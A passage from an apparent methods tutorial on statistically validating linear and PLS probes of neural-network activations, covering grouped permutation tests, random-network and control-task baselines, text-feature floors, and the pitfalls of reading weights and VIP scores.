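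When all rows in a group share a label, the shuffle must swap labels between whole groups. *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad, 2026) shows why. One control used 100 questions from each of 16 subjects in MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, and divided the subjects alphabetically into two meaningless classes of eight. A probe on the language model OLMo 3 7B, with questions from every subject in both the training and test sets, reached a macro-F1 (the average of the two classes' F1 scores) of 0.80. Shuffling the labels of individual questions gave *p* = 0.0001. With whole subjects held out for testing and labels shuffled between subjects, the macro-F1 was 0.57 and *p* was 0.23.

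The first probe had learned to recognise the subject of each question. That was enough to predict the real labels, because all questions in a subject share the same label. After the shuffle, questions in the same subject, such as anatomy, had different labels, so recognising the subject no longer helped. The shuffled runs therefore scored far too low to be a fair comparison.

When there are few groups, there are also few ways to shuffle their labels. Sixteen subjects can be divided into two classes of eight in 12,870 ways, and Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad ran them all instead of drawing a random sample. Swapping the names of the two classes leaves the score unchanged, so the smallest possible *p* is 2/12,870. With five subjects per class, it is 2/252, or about 0.008, no matter how many questions each subject has.

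When labels vary within a group, the shuffle should stay within the group. If a dataset has one true and one false statement about each city, the shuffle should swap each city's two labels independently, with probability one half. An unrestricted shuffle would label both statements true for some cities and both false for others, which never happens in the real data. Shuffling within groups can also control for a known confounder. If true statements are more common in some topics than in others, shuffling within topics preserves that imbalance in every null run, so a probe that only detects the topic will not get a small *p*.

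Labels on individual tokens tend to come in runs, such as all the words of a deceptive sentence. Shuffling these labels within a text breaks up the runs and can make the null too narrow. Sliding the whole sequence of labels along the text by a random distance, wrapping the end around to the start, keeps most runs intact.

### Reporting the best of many layers

If the claim concerns the best layer, the researcher must also take the highest score across layers from each shuffled run. These maxima form a null distribution that is higher than the null for any single layer. To make claims about several layers, the researcher can compare each layer's real score with the 95th percentile of these maxima. If the labels are unrelated to the activations at every layer, the chance that any layer's score exceeds that threshold is about 5 per cent.

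The same shuffle has to apply to all layers, because neighbouring layers hold similar activations and their scores rise or fall together by chance. Drawing a new shuffle for each layer would destroy this correlation. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad reselected the site (the layer and the part of it they read from) for each of the 12,870 arrangements. Their selection used all 16 subjects, so the reported score of the chosen site is not fully held out. The *p*-value is still valid, because they selected the site in the same way for every arrangement.

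The correlation between layers matters even more when the claim is about where a concept first appears. In *One Mistake, Three Layers*, Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) studied Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structure of proteins together with the molecules bound to them. They fitted probes at each of its 48 blocks to predict which residues (the units of a protein chain) line a binding pocket. To build the null, they shuffled the labels within each protein 100 times, used the same shuffles at every block, and set a 5 per cent threshold for each block.

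Accepting the first block above its threshold would have found a starting point in about 70 per cent of the shuffled runs. Requiring three consecutive blocks reduced this to between 12 and 17 per cent, and requiring five reduced it to between 4 and 7 per cent. If the blocks had been independent, three in a row would have occurred in fewer than 1 per cent of runs, so the three-block rule is more than ten times as lenient as independence would imply.

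In simulated data with strongly correlated layers and a weak signal that began at layer 20, the three-layer rule placed the start at layer 1, while the five-layer rule correctly placed it at layer 20. The number of layers needed depends on how strongly a model's layers are correlated, so five won't suit every model, but anyone can repeat the count on their own shuffled runs.

### A cheaper test, and one for each component

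Lenartowicz and Plisiecki developed their tests partly to avoid refitting everything for every shuffle. Both tests start by splitting the rows into random halves, fitting one PLS component on one half, and correlating its predictions with the labels in the other half. They repeat this for *J* random splits and convert each correlation *r* to *z* = arctanh(*r*), which has a distribution closer to normal.

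An ordinary *t*-test would divide the average *z* by *S*/√*J*, where *S* is the standard deviation across splits. That is wrong because the splits reuse the same rows. One could make any average significant by adding splits, without collecting any new data. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki use a correction that Nadeau and Bengio proposed in 2003,

*t* = *z̄* / (*S*√(1/*J* + *n*₂/*n*₁)),

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of training and test rows. With 50 splits into halves, the denominator is 1.01*S* instead of 0.14*S*, so *t* is about seven times smaller. On one set of near-infrared spectra, the uncorrected test rejected 30 per cent of the time when there was nothing to find.

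The corrected test needs no shuffling, but it is an approximation. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki consider it safe with at least 25 rows and a *stable rank* of at least 3. The stable rank is the total variance of the standardised columns divided by the variance of their first principal component, so that component may hold at most a third of the variance. If one direction dominates, every training half returns that direction, apart from its sign, and the splits all measure the same quantity. In 25 simulated designs with no association, this rule flagged every design whose false-positive rate was off at the 5 or 10 per cent level.

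Spectra often fail this check. Activations may pass it even when a massive activation dominates the raw variance, because standardising gives every coordinate equal weight. The approximation is less reliable at the 1 per cent level, so it is a poor choice when correcting for many layers or concepts.

The exact test shuffles the labels but keeps the splits fixed. It is cheap because the predictions of a one-component PLS fit are proportional to

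*X*_test *X*_trainᵀ *y*_train.

The product of the two activation matrices does not depend on the labels, so the computer calculates it once per split and, for each shuffle, only has to multiply it by a new vector. With 200 rows, the exact test took 2.5 times as long as the *t*-test for 1,200 variables and 1.15 times as long for 20,000. On the word-pleasantness data, a conventional permutation test of Q² took 115 to 125 times as long as the *t*-test. In simulations, the conventional test detected planted signals no more often than the new tests did.

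With two classes, the exact test also applies to the usual steering vector, but it only tests prediction. The proof assumes independent rows. Grouped prompts would require splitting by group and restricting the shuffles as described above, which takes little extra computation with the stored matrices. Any step that uses the labels to select variables again requires the full computation of refitting. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki also ran the exact test on a ridge probe and on supervised PCA, where it kept its false-positive rate at the 5 and 10 per cent levels. They did not try it on the activations of deep networks.

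They test the components in the order PLS extracts them. After testing the first, they subtract what it accounts for, test the second on the remainder, and so on, stopping at the first component that is not significant. This sequence needs no correction for the number of tests. A false positive can occur only if the first component without a real association passes, which has a probability of at most 5 per cent if the test at that step is valid.

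They prove this validity only for a stricter version that uses a single split and subtracts the earlier components using the training half alone. For repeated splits they rely on simulations, in which the sequence continued past a single planted component in at most 4.9 per cent of runs at the 5 per cent level. Shuffling after subtracting components on the full data is not exact, and in the same simulations the rate was 5.9 per cent. A significant second component predicts something the first one missed, but it may only correct the first, as with word pleasantness.

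### Intercepts in place of p-values

Metabolomics researchers, who measure hundreds of small molecules in blood or urine, have used permutation with PLS for years, but many summarise the result in a way that defeats its purpose. They plot each shuffled model's R² and Q² against the correlation between its shuffled labels and the real ones, with the real model at a correlation of 1. They then draw a regression line through the points for each statistic and find its intercept at a correlation of 0. They commonly call the model valid if the Q² intercept is below zero.

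*Stratum-specific serum metabolic reprogramming in Saanen goats with graded Brucella serological reactivity* (Zhao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) followed this rule. The study measured 699 metabolites in the blood of 24 goats, of which eight had no antibodies to *Brucella* bacteria, eight reacted weakly and eight reacted strongly. A PLS model fitted to each pair of groups gave R² values of 0.98 to 0.99 and Q² values of 0.54 to 0.84. After 1,000 shuffles, the R² intercepts were 0.90 to 0.93 and the Q² intercepts were −0.58 to −0.62. Zhao and colleagues took these figures to indicate "the absence of model overfitting".

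The R² intercepts, by contrast, show that the same method still accounts for about 90 per cent of the label variance in the animals used for the fit when the labels are meaningless. The R² of 0.98 for the real labels is therefore almost uninformative. The formulas for random labels predict a value close to 90 per cent with 16 animals and 699 variables.

A negative Q² intercept is no better as evidence, because it mainly describes the shuffled models, which should predict badly. If the real model were worthless and had a Q² of −0.6 like the others, the line would be flat, its intercept would be −0.6, and the model would still pass. The test should instead count how many of the 1,000 shuffled models had a Q² at least as high as the real model's. Zhao and colleagues could have calculated a *p*-value from that count, using the runs they already had.

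The groups probably do differ. Leave-one-out predictions were correct for 14 or 15 of the 16 animals in each comparison, and a Q² of 0.84 is far from the shuffled values. Zhao and colleagues also urge caution about the high R² and call for replication in more animals. Their conclusion may well be right, but the intercepts don't support it.

### Association by any route

Even if the count had given *p* = 0.001 for the goats, that would not show that the difference was due to *Brucella*. Zhao and colleagues could not fully control for the animals' diet, farm of origin or physiological condition, and the permutation test would have given the same *p*-value if different feed had caused the same difference in the measurements. Shuffling breaks every link between the labels and the measurements at once, so rejecting the null shows that at least one link exists but not which one.

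Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, draw a stronger conclusion from shuffled labels. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, each with its correct answer and a wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every question and answer in four styles, from textbook prose to internet slang. Probes then used the activations of four language models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, to predict whether the answer was correct. Their AUROC was 0.71 to 0.77 with real labels and averaged 0.49 with shuffled training labels. Mishra and colleagues say this confirms that the signal is "correctness-driven rather than spurious activation structure".

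The two figures are not quite comparable, because 0.49 is an average over all layers. The main results use the best layer, and on that basis the shuffled AUROC averaged 0.56 and reached 0.62 in one case. A clear gap remains, so the association with the labels is real. But the labels also correlate with anything else that distinguishes the right answers from the wrong ones, such as how exam writers phrase a plausible mistake or how Claude rewords it. A probe that relied entirely on such cues would also fall to chance when the labels were shuffled.

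Other results by Mishra and colleagues suggest that such cues contribute. On MedCMQA, a set of questions from Indian entrance exams, the same probes' AUROC dropped by 0.21, to an average of 0.56. It stayed there when Claude rewrote 100 of the questions in the style of MedQA without changing the answers, but rose to 0.73 when Claude also rewrote the answers to follow the conventions of the training data. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the signal partly depends on the structure of the dataset.

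Wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. The probes' scores fell by only 0.03 on medical specialties they had not seen in training. In the two larger models, they reached about 0.7 on questions that patients posted online, where the wrong claims differed from the correct ones by a minimal edit. Each of these comparisons is better evidence of what the probe detects than the shuffled labels are.

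A permutation test can also address the narrower question of whether activations predict the labels better than the text alone, if the statistic is the difference between the two scores. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad used one to study whether models process knowledge questions and reasoning questions differently. Their probes distinguished eight knowledge subjects from eight reasoning subjects with a macro-F1 of 0.78 to 0.81, and a test that shuffled the labels of whole subjects rejected the null in all five models (*p* between 0.002 and 0.004). The same kind of classifier scored 0.76 when given only short sequences of characters from the prompts. The activations' advantage over the text was 0.02 to 0.07, with *p*-values between 0.18 and 0.44.

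A test on 16 subjects can easily miss a real advantage. When Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad added an artificial site with a signal four standard deviations strong, the full procedure missed it in all ten attempts. The large *p*-values therefore do not rule out that the activations hold information about knowledge and reasoning that the wording does not.

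## Comparing the result with untrained networks and simple baselines

A permutation test cannot show whether an association comes from the wording of the inputs, the architecture or something the network learned. To support the claim that the network learned the concept, researchers have to repeat the analysis on something that cannot have learned it, such as an untrained network, and show that the trained network does better.

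### A dead salmon and a random network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 brain-scanning study. Researchers put a dead salmon in the scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. The analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that significantly predicted the emotional situations, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests.

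The equivalent test for language models used BERT, an early transformer, with random weights. The analysis averaged the network's activations over each of 300 sentences from film reviews. Several principal components correlated with whether the review was positive (*p* < 0.05), and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance. A correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations. But no correction removes effects that are large compared with chance and no larger than those in a random network, because the random network's activations do predict the label.

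Supervised projections can find concept directions in an untrained network because a random network still gives each word its own vector. Let *f* list the relative frequency of each word in a text, and let the rows of *E* be the random word vectors. The average vector of the text is *E*ᵀ*f*. Suppose a weighted sum of the word frequencies, *f*ᵀ*u*, predicts sentiment, with positive weights for words like "wonderful" and negative ones for words like "dull". Projecting the average vector onto the direction *E*ᵀ*u* gives the score *f*ᵀ*EE*ᵀ*u*. Random vectors with hundreds of entries are nearly at right angles to one another, so *EE*ᵀ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix and the score is close to a multiple of *f*ᵀ*u*. The random layers that follow distort this signal but need not erase it.

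The paper's appendix makes the comparison a formal test by repeating the analysis on 100 networks with fresh random weights. It computes *p* as in a permutation test, with these networks in place of the shuffled runs.

On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers differed significantly. The third task was to predict the coordinates of places from their names with the small model Pythia-160M. For this task, the random networks kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, and only the layers above were randomised. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. By its last layers, the trained model was about 25 standard deviations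 above the random networks. This standard deviation measures how much the random networks differ from one another, so if they hardly differ, a modest gain in R² is enough to produce a figure of 25.

The gap between trained and untrained networks is clearer in newer models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for features in the individual coordinates of three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters. Average scores, where 0.5 is chance, were 0.76 to 0.84 in the trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 with random weights. Each comparison used a single random network.

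### Which network to compare with

A *network null* is the same analysis run on a network that cannot have learned the concept, or cannot have learned it in the way the researcher claims. Using a network with random weights is only one way to do this.

| Network null | What stays trained | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Nothing | Could the architecture and the inputs produce this result without training? |
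| Random layers above trained embeddings | The vector for each token | Is the information already in the separate tokens? |
| One re-initialised block | All other blocks | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
| Random rotation of the activations | Everything | Does the result depend on the individual coordinates? |
| Early checkpoint | Whatever the network learned in its first steps | Did the network acquire the information later in training? |

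Whether the baseline keeps the trained embeddings matters for the place names. Embeddings are also learned during training, so a network that barely beats random layers on top of trained embeddings may still have learned a lot about geography and stored most of it in the embeddings.

Rotating the activations cannot test a claim about a concept direction, because rotating the weights to match gives the same scores as before. The rotation also preserves the length of the weight vector, so a ridge probe or a PLS fit predicts exactly as well, provided the columns are not standardised after the rotation. Rotated activations are useful for testing claims about single neurons, such as the claim that coordinate 1,203 responds to deception. If random mixtures of coordinates look equally meaningful, that neuron is not special.

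### Control tasks

A probe can also score well by recognising the input and memorising a label for it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, a language model that preceded BERT. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe that recognises words can therefore do well on new sentences, which would be impossible if each occurrence had its own random label. Their measure, *selectivity*, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

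A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network could have reached its score largely by memorising words, and even the linear probe memorised a good deal.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the reasoning behind control tasks, which is that random labels cannot be in the activations, so any success must come from the probe. Its method, which obtains labels by prompting the model, reached 74 per cent on the random parts of speech, although other tests suggested that it was the least likely to learn the task by itself. The control task requires only the word's identity, which is in the activations. Low selectivity therefore shows that word identity is easy to read,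 and not necessarily that the probe is too powerful. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative that needs less tuning of the probe. It measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, so it reflects both the final accuracy and the effort needed to learn the task.

Control tasks are suitable for testing concept directions if their random labels are assigned according to whatever the probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning lead to success when patched into another run. Activations from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another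 shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 AUROC, so they detect more than position.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, combined control tasks with early checkpoints. They fitted probes for 12 concepts at 19 points in the training of two Pythia models, starting at step 1. At each point, they measured how strongly the gradient of the training loss was concentrated in the concept's subspace, and subtracted the same measure for the control task. In the larger model, the difference was positive in 59 per cent of measurements during the first 32 steps and in 90 per cent from step 64 on. For most concepts, the difference first peaked before the steepest rise in selectivity. This is better evidence of learning than a comparison of the start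 and end of training, because it connects the direction to the training process.

### What the text predicts without the network

A baseline can use only surface features of the text, without a network. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) tested six such features, including length, hedging and the number of negations, on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of true and false answers. Using all six identified the true answers with 69 per cent accuracy, which fell to 62.5 per cent without the number of negations. A truth probe that scored 69 per cent on the same answers might therefore have detected only these surface features.

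Garg calls the score from such features the *floor* and the best score that the full input allows the *ceiling*. The gap between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For published probes on language models, Garg set the ceiling to 1, which can only make this share smaller. The scores below are accuracies, except those for New York, which are R² values.

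| What the probe predicts | What the baseline sees | Baseline | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places in New York City | Short character sequences in the name | 0.33 | 0.22 and 0.36 (two model sizes) |
| Black, white or empty squares in the game Othello | Who placed each disc, ignoring later flips | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| The same board as "mine", "theirs" or empty | The same | 0.81 | 0.99 |
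| Truth of Spanish translations, after training on number comparisons | Character and word sequences | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Age, gender, education and status of a chatbot's user | Word sequences in the conversation | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |

An accuracy of 0.94 for user attributes is therefore weaker evidence than an R² of 0.7 for places around the world, which would exceed the 0.61 obtained from names alone. The user probes may still have found something, but accuracy cannot show whether they did, because the role-played conversations were written to reveal the attributes.

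The truth probes from Marks and Tegmark hold up well. Wording alone predicts truth within the number comparisons with an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99, so a probe's success there would be weak evidence that it detects truth. Transfer from number comparisons to translations is stronger evidence. The text baseline fails at this transfer, which rules out shared wording as the explanation but not every other cue. It had little chance of succeeding, because few character sequences from number comparisons recur in Spanish vocabulary. Probes trained on affirmed and negated sentences about cities also scored 0.96 to 0.99 on negated translations, which is evidence against the suggestion that they merely track how closely two terms are associated.

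Beating a baseline means little if the baseline is weak. *Represented but misread* (2026), which studies whether models represent who wrote a text, used baselines based on character sequences, word sequences, 14 statistics such as sentence length, and the average input embedding. The embedding is the strictest of these in one respect, because it includes what the network learned about single words. *Structured but Silent* (2026) went further and built 220 queries with misleading surface cues. Its probes predicted all three aspects of what a query required in 60 per cent of cases, against 36 to 39 per cent for three text baselines. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires one of its probes to beat a text baseline by at least ten points. A fixed margin prevents researchers from counting a trivial gain as a success, but whether ten points is large depends on the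 number of test items.

### The baseline is an estimate too

Braun (2026) found in *Excess Separability* that subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the probe's and testing what remains can be badly misleading. Braun wanted to know whether a probe could detect that a model had seen benchmark questions in training, by separating suspect questions from others that the model had not seen. Any difference in wording would also separate the two sets, so Braun specified a set of nuisance features in advance: average token embeddings, character sequences, statistics of length and punctuation, and the probabilities that an unrelated language model assigns to the text.

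In simulations with nothing to detect, the subtraction test gave false positives 3 per cent of the time with 96 nuisance features, as many as the simulated activations had, and 99 per cent of the time with 1,200. The extra features made the fitted direction noisier (see the section on sample size), which lowered the baseline's accuracy from 0.65 to 0.57 and made the probe appear to have an advantage. The same error is easy to make with real text, because word counts often have far more columns than activations. A probe's advantage over a word-count baseline is more convincing if the baseline has a well-chosen penalty and the probe also beats a version with fewer columns.

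Braun's solution was to test how accuracy changes from layer to layer. If the layers receive weights *a*_ℓ that sum to zero, any constant baseline *b* cancels:

Σ *a*_ℓ(accuracy_ℓ − *b*) = Σ *a*_ℓ accuracy_ℓ.

This fails because differences in wording are easier to read at some layers than at others. Braun measured the variation by splitting the unseen questions into two groups that differed in wording about as much as the real sets did. In Pythia models, accuracy at separating such groups varied by up to 29 points across layers. The final method subtracts each layer's accuracy on these placebo groups from its accuracy on the real sets.

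On WikiMIA, a common test set for this problem, a classifier without access to the model reached an accuracy of 0.86 because the "seen" texts are older than the "unseen" ones. The layer test was also significant, but under Braun's protocol, no conclusion can be drawn from sets that differ so much in wording. Braun ran a fairer test on models trained by Oren and colleagues, who had inserted randomly chosen benchmark questions into the training data 7 or 50 times. Only one of four comparisons gave a promising result (*p* = 0.0075). When Braun recomputed the placebo profile with eight different splits, it varied more than the permutation null did, and including that variation raised *p* to 0.0745. The promising result also came from the questions inserted 7 times, although 50 repetitions should have left a stronger trace.

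### Brain recordings that pass one test and not the other

*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) applied both kinds of null to the same probes. EEG records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Several groups have trained large networks on these recordings, and Zare asked whether the networks' activations help to diagnose patients.

One of these networks, BIOT, distinguished 36 people with Alzheimer's disease from 29 healthy people with an AUROC of 0.836. When Zare shuffled the diagnoses between participants, the average AUROC fell to 0.503, and none of 100 shuffles matched the real result (*p* = 0.0099). But this test did not compare BIOT with an untrained network or a simple baseline. BIOT with random weights scored 0.835, and so did a set of handcrafted features, such as the power in different frequency bands.

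Training could have produced a useful gain or a loss, because the interval for the difference between trained and random BIOT ran from −4.6 to 6.0 percentage points. Zare's interval accounts for the choice of participants but is based on a single random network. The test in *The Dead Salmons* used 100 random networks but only one fixed set of sentences. A convincing comparison needs to vary both the random networks and the participants or sentences.

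The results for REVE, a larger network, depended on the task. In detecting seizures it scored 0.793, compared with 0.691 with random weights and 0.502 with shuffled labels, which suggests that its training helped. It beat the best handcrafted comparison by 5.4 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 11.2. On 1,187 recordings from a Korean hospital, divided into normal cognition, mild impairment and dementia, trained REVE scored 0.570, REVE with random weights 0.667, and simple features 0.734. One possible reason for trained REVE's low score is that Zare kept only the 50 leading principal components of its activations, and training may have filled those with variation unrelated to diagnosis.

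Zare sets four conditions for crediting a network's training: the network must beat the stronger handcrafted features, the interval for that lead must exclude zero, the test data must not overlap with the training data, and the network must beat both random weights and shuffled labels. No task met all four. Zare drew up these conditions after seeing the results, so they serve more as a proposal for later studies than as a test of these networks.

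### A worked example

Suppose a truth probe gives the following results on held-out statements. The numbers are invented.

| Analysis | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.86 |
| Same network with random weights | 0.78 |
| Word counts | 0.80 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.50 |

The comparison with shuffled labels shows that the activations somehow predict truth. The probe scores 0.36 above chance, but a probe on an untrained network scores 0.28 above chance, so most of the gain does not depend on training the network. Word counts are the stronger baseline, and the probe beats them by 0.06. That is 30 per cent of the possible improvement over word counts if the maximum score is 1.

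The 0.06 lead over word counts could be noise if the test set is small. If the errors of the two AUROCs have a correlation of 0.5, a 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 0.02 to 0.10 with 200 true and 200 false statements, and from about −0.02 to 0.14 with 50 of each. In the larger study, the researchers can claim that the trained network's activations predict truth somewhat better than word counts do. If the 0.08 lead over random weights holds up across several random networks, they can also claim that training made some of this information easier to read. In the smaller study, they can claim only an association between activations and truth.

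In either case, researchers should not claim that the network "represents truth with an AUROC of 0.86", because this implies that the whole score reflects something learned. They also cannot attribute 0.78 of the score to the architecture and 0.08 to training, because the trained network may reach 0.86 without relying on any of the cues behind the random network's 0.78.

### Random networks as feature maps

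All comparisons with random networks face a serious objection, which is that a high probe score from random weights doesn't show that the trained network lacks the concept. A random network turns its input into thousands of different mixtures, and a linear probe can combine these into a good predictor of many labels. Machine-learning researchers use random features this way on purpose. The high score may therefore show only that the task is easy given the input and enough labels.

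Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe on an untrained network built on ELMo's word vectors identified parts of speech with 96.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 96.6 per cent for a probe on ELMo's second trained layer. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 points for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer, so the probe on the trained layer depended less on recognising individual words. *The Dead Salmons* similarly warns that layers in its own experiment that fail to beat the random networks may still hold information about parts of speech.

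The reply correctly limits what a high baseline can refute, but it doesn't restore the original claim. An activation cannot contain more information about the label than the input that produced it, so training the network can only make the information easier to extract. A claim that a network learned a concept needs evidence that this happened, and similar accuracy with plentiful labels provides none. Training the probes on fewer labels can reveal a difference. Hewitt and Liang cite work by Zhang and Bowman in which probes predicted parts of speech almost equally well from trained and untrained networks, but did clearly better on the trained networks when they had less training data. In the invented example, if training the probes on a tenth of the labels left the trained network at 0.84 but reduced the random network and the word counts to 0.65, the case for learning would be much stronger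 than the original lead of 0.06 suggests.

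## Reading weights, loadings and VIP scores

A direction is a list of 4,096 weights, one per coordinate. Each weight depends on all the coordinates that vary with its own, so the largest weights can be a very poor guide to which coordinates carry the concept. This applies even to a direction that outperforms shuffled labels, untrained networks and word counts.

### Weights, loadings and importance

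PLS returns several lists of numbers. The *weights* of component *a*, the unit vector *w*ₐ, multiply the activation to give the score *t*ₐ. The *loadings* *p*ₐ are the slopes from regressing each coordinate on that score, so they describe how the coordinate moves when the score does. (Helmer and colleagues use the word for the corresponding correlations.) From the second component on, the weights apply to deflated activations. Reading the original activations takes the *regression coefficients*,

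*b* = *W*(*P*ᵀ*W*)⁻¹*q*,

where the columns of *W* and *P* are the weights and loadings, and *q* lists the slopes of the label on the scores.

Chemometricians often condense all this into one number per coordinate, the *VIP score* (variable importance in projection). If there are *p* coordinates and component *a* accounts for an amount *S*ₐ = *q*ₐ²*t*ₐᵀ*t*ₐ of the label's sum of squares, the score of coordinate *j* is

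VIPⱼ = √( *p* × Σₐ *S*ₐ*w*ⱼₐ² / Σₐ *S*ₐ ).

The fraction averages the coordinate's squared weights over the components, counting each component in proportion to the label variance it explains. With one component, the formula reduces to √*p* × |*w*ⱼ|. If the columns are standardised, this equals the coordinate's absolute correlation with the label, divided by the root mean square of all the coordinates' correlations with the label.

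### A cut-off that always selects something

Many analysts call a variable important if its VIP score exceeds 1, the default threshold in the R package plsVarSel, by Mehmood, Liland and Sæbø. Each weight vector has length 1, so the squared VIP scores of all *p* coordinates add up to *p*. The average squared score is therefore 1 for any data and any labels, and some coordinates exceed the threshold unless all the scores are equal.

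On pure noise, the number that do is easy to work out. Suppose the coordinates are independent, have equal variance and are unrelated to the label. Their sample covariances with the label, *c*ⱼ, are then roughly independent normal variables with mean zero and a common variance σ². With one component,

VIPⱼ² = *p* × *c*ⱼ² / Σ*c*² ≈ *c*ⱼ²/σ²,

because the average of *c*² over thousands of coordinates is close to σ². The square of a standard normal variable has a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which exceeds 1 with a probability of 0.317. About 32 per cent of the coordinates, or 1,300 of 4,096, therefore look important. The number of statements has dropped out of the calculation, so collecting more data would not shorten the list. Adding a second component that explains as much label variance as the first would lengthen it slightly, to 37 per cent.

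The plsVarSel routine repeatedly removes the variables below the threshold and refits the model, stopping when the model performs best. After each round, the scores of the remaining variables average 1 again, so some variables fall below the threshold however relevant they are. The stopping point depends entirely on the performance measure, which has to be computed on data not used for selection.

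Massive activations produce the opposite problem, a list with very few coordinates. If one of 4,096 unscaled coordinates has 97 per cent of the variance and the labels are random, its VIP score is typically about 60, close to the maximum of 64, and hardly any other coordinate reaches 1. That coordinate scores highly because of its variance, not because it is related to the concept.

### A null and an interval for VIP

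A permutation null can replace the fixed cut-off of 1. The analyst follows the permutation procedure described earlier and stores the VIP scores from every shuffled run. To test one coordinate chosen in advance, the analyst can compare its real score with its own shuffled scores. An analyst who picks the highest scores from the list should instead compare them with the largest score in each shuffled run, for the same reason as when reporting the best of many layers. With 4,096 independent noise coordinates and one component, that largest score exceeds about 4.4 in 5 per cent of runs, so 4.4 would be a much more suitable threshold than 1.

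Even with a proper null, VIP scores are relative to one another. If every coordinate had a correlation of 0.3 with the label, all the scores would be close to 1 and none would pass the test, although every coordinate would be associated with the concept. The test on VIP scores detects associations concentrated in a few coordinates. To test whether a coordinate is associated with the label at all, one can run the same shuffles on its covariance with the label, which does not depend on the other coordinates' covariances.

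A bootstrap interval shows how much a coordinate's score varies from sample to sample. The analyst draws whole groups of rows with replacement, refits, and takes the range that holds the middle 95 per cent of the coordinate's scores. On its own, this interval can make a noise coordinate look important if its score was high by chance in the original sample, because the chance covariance carries over into the bootstrap samples. Resampling also adds more noise of about the same size to every covariance, which raises their root mean square by a factor of √2. A noise coordinate with an original VIP score of 4 would therefore have an interval from about 1.4 to 4.2. By the same calculation, about three of 4,096 noise coordinates would have an interval entirely above 1.

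The bootstrap therefore needs to be combined with a permutation null. Afanador, Tran and Buydens (2013), in *Use of the bootstrap and permutation methods*, did this for drug manufacturing, where each batch has hundreds of process variables. Boccard and Rudaz (2026), in *Assessing variable importance stability using resampling strategies to enhance model interpretability*, compute VIP scores across bootstrap samples with real labels and again with shuffled labels, then compare the two distributions for each variable. In their benchmark, this gave more stable selections than established methods. With PLS, stability alone is weak evidence, for the reasons given in the section on sample size.

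### The best reader can weight a neuron that carries no signal

Suppose neuron 1 carries a signal plus noise, *s* + *d*, and neuron 2 carries only the same noise, *d*. Subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 recovers the signal exactly, so the best linear decoder has weights (1, −1). Someone who treated the size of these weights as importance would wrongly conclude that both neurons carry the signal equally. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) use this example, with a heartbeat as the noise, to warn brain researchers in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Statisticians call neuron 2 a suppressor because it contributes only by cancelling the noise in neuron 1.

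The table shows the value of each measure when the label is *s*, the signal has variance 1 and the noise has variance 9. The last two rows are defined below.

| Measure | Neuron 1 (signal and noise) | Neuron 2 (noise only) |
|---|---|---|
| Least-squares weight | 1 | −1 |
| Weight on the first PLS component | 1 | 0 |
| Loading on the first PLS component | 1 | 0.9 |
| VIP score, one component | 1.41 | 0 |
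| VIP score, two components | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| Pattern of the least-squares score | 1 | 0 |
| Selectivity ratio, two components | 0.11 | 0 |

Adding the second component reverses the order of the VIP scores. Neuron 2 has no covariance with the label, so the first component is neuron 1 alone, which accounts for only 10 per cent of the label variance. The second component uses neuron 2 to cancel the noise and accounts for the other 90 per cent, so neuron 2 gets the higher score. With a cut-off of 1, an analyst would keep neuron 2, which has no signal, and discard neuron 1, which does. The scores correctly show that prediction depends mostly on neuron 2, and are misleading only when used to locate the signal.

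A suppressor can also have the larger weight. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the class means differ in the first channel but not in the second, yet the best discriminant gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. Including the second channel raises the correlation with the label from 0.83 to 0.92. The sign of a weight can also differ from the sign of the coordinate's relation to the concept.

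### From weights to a pattern

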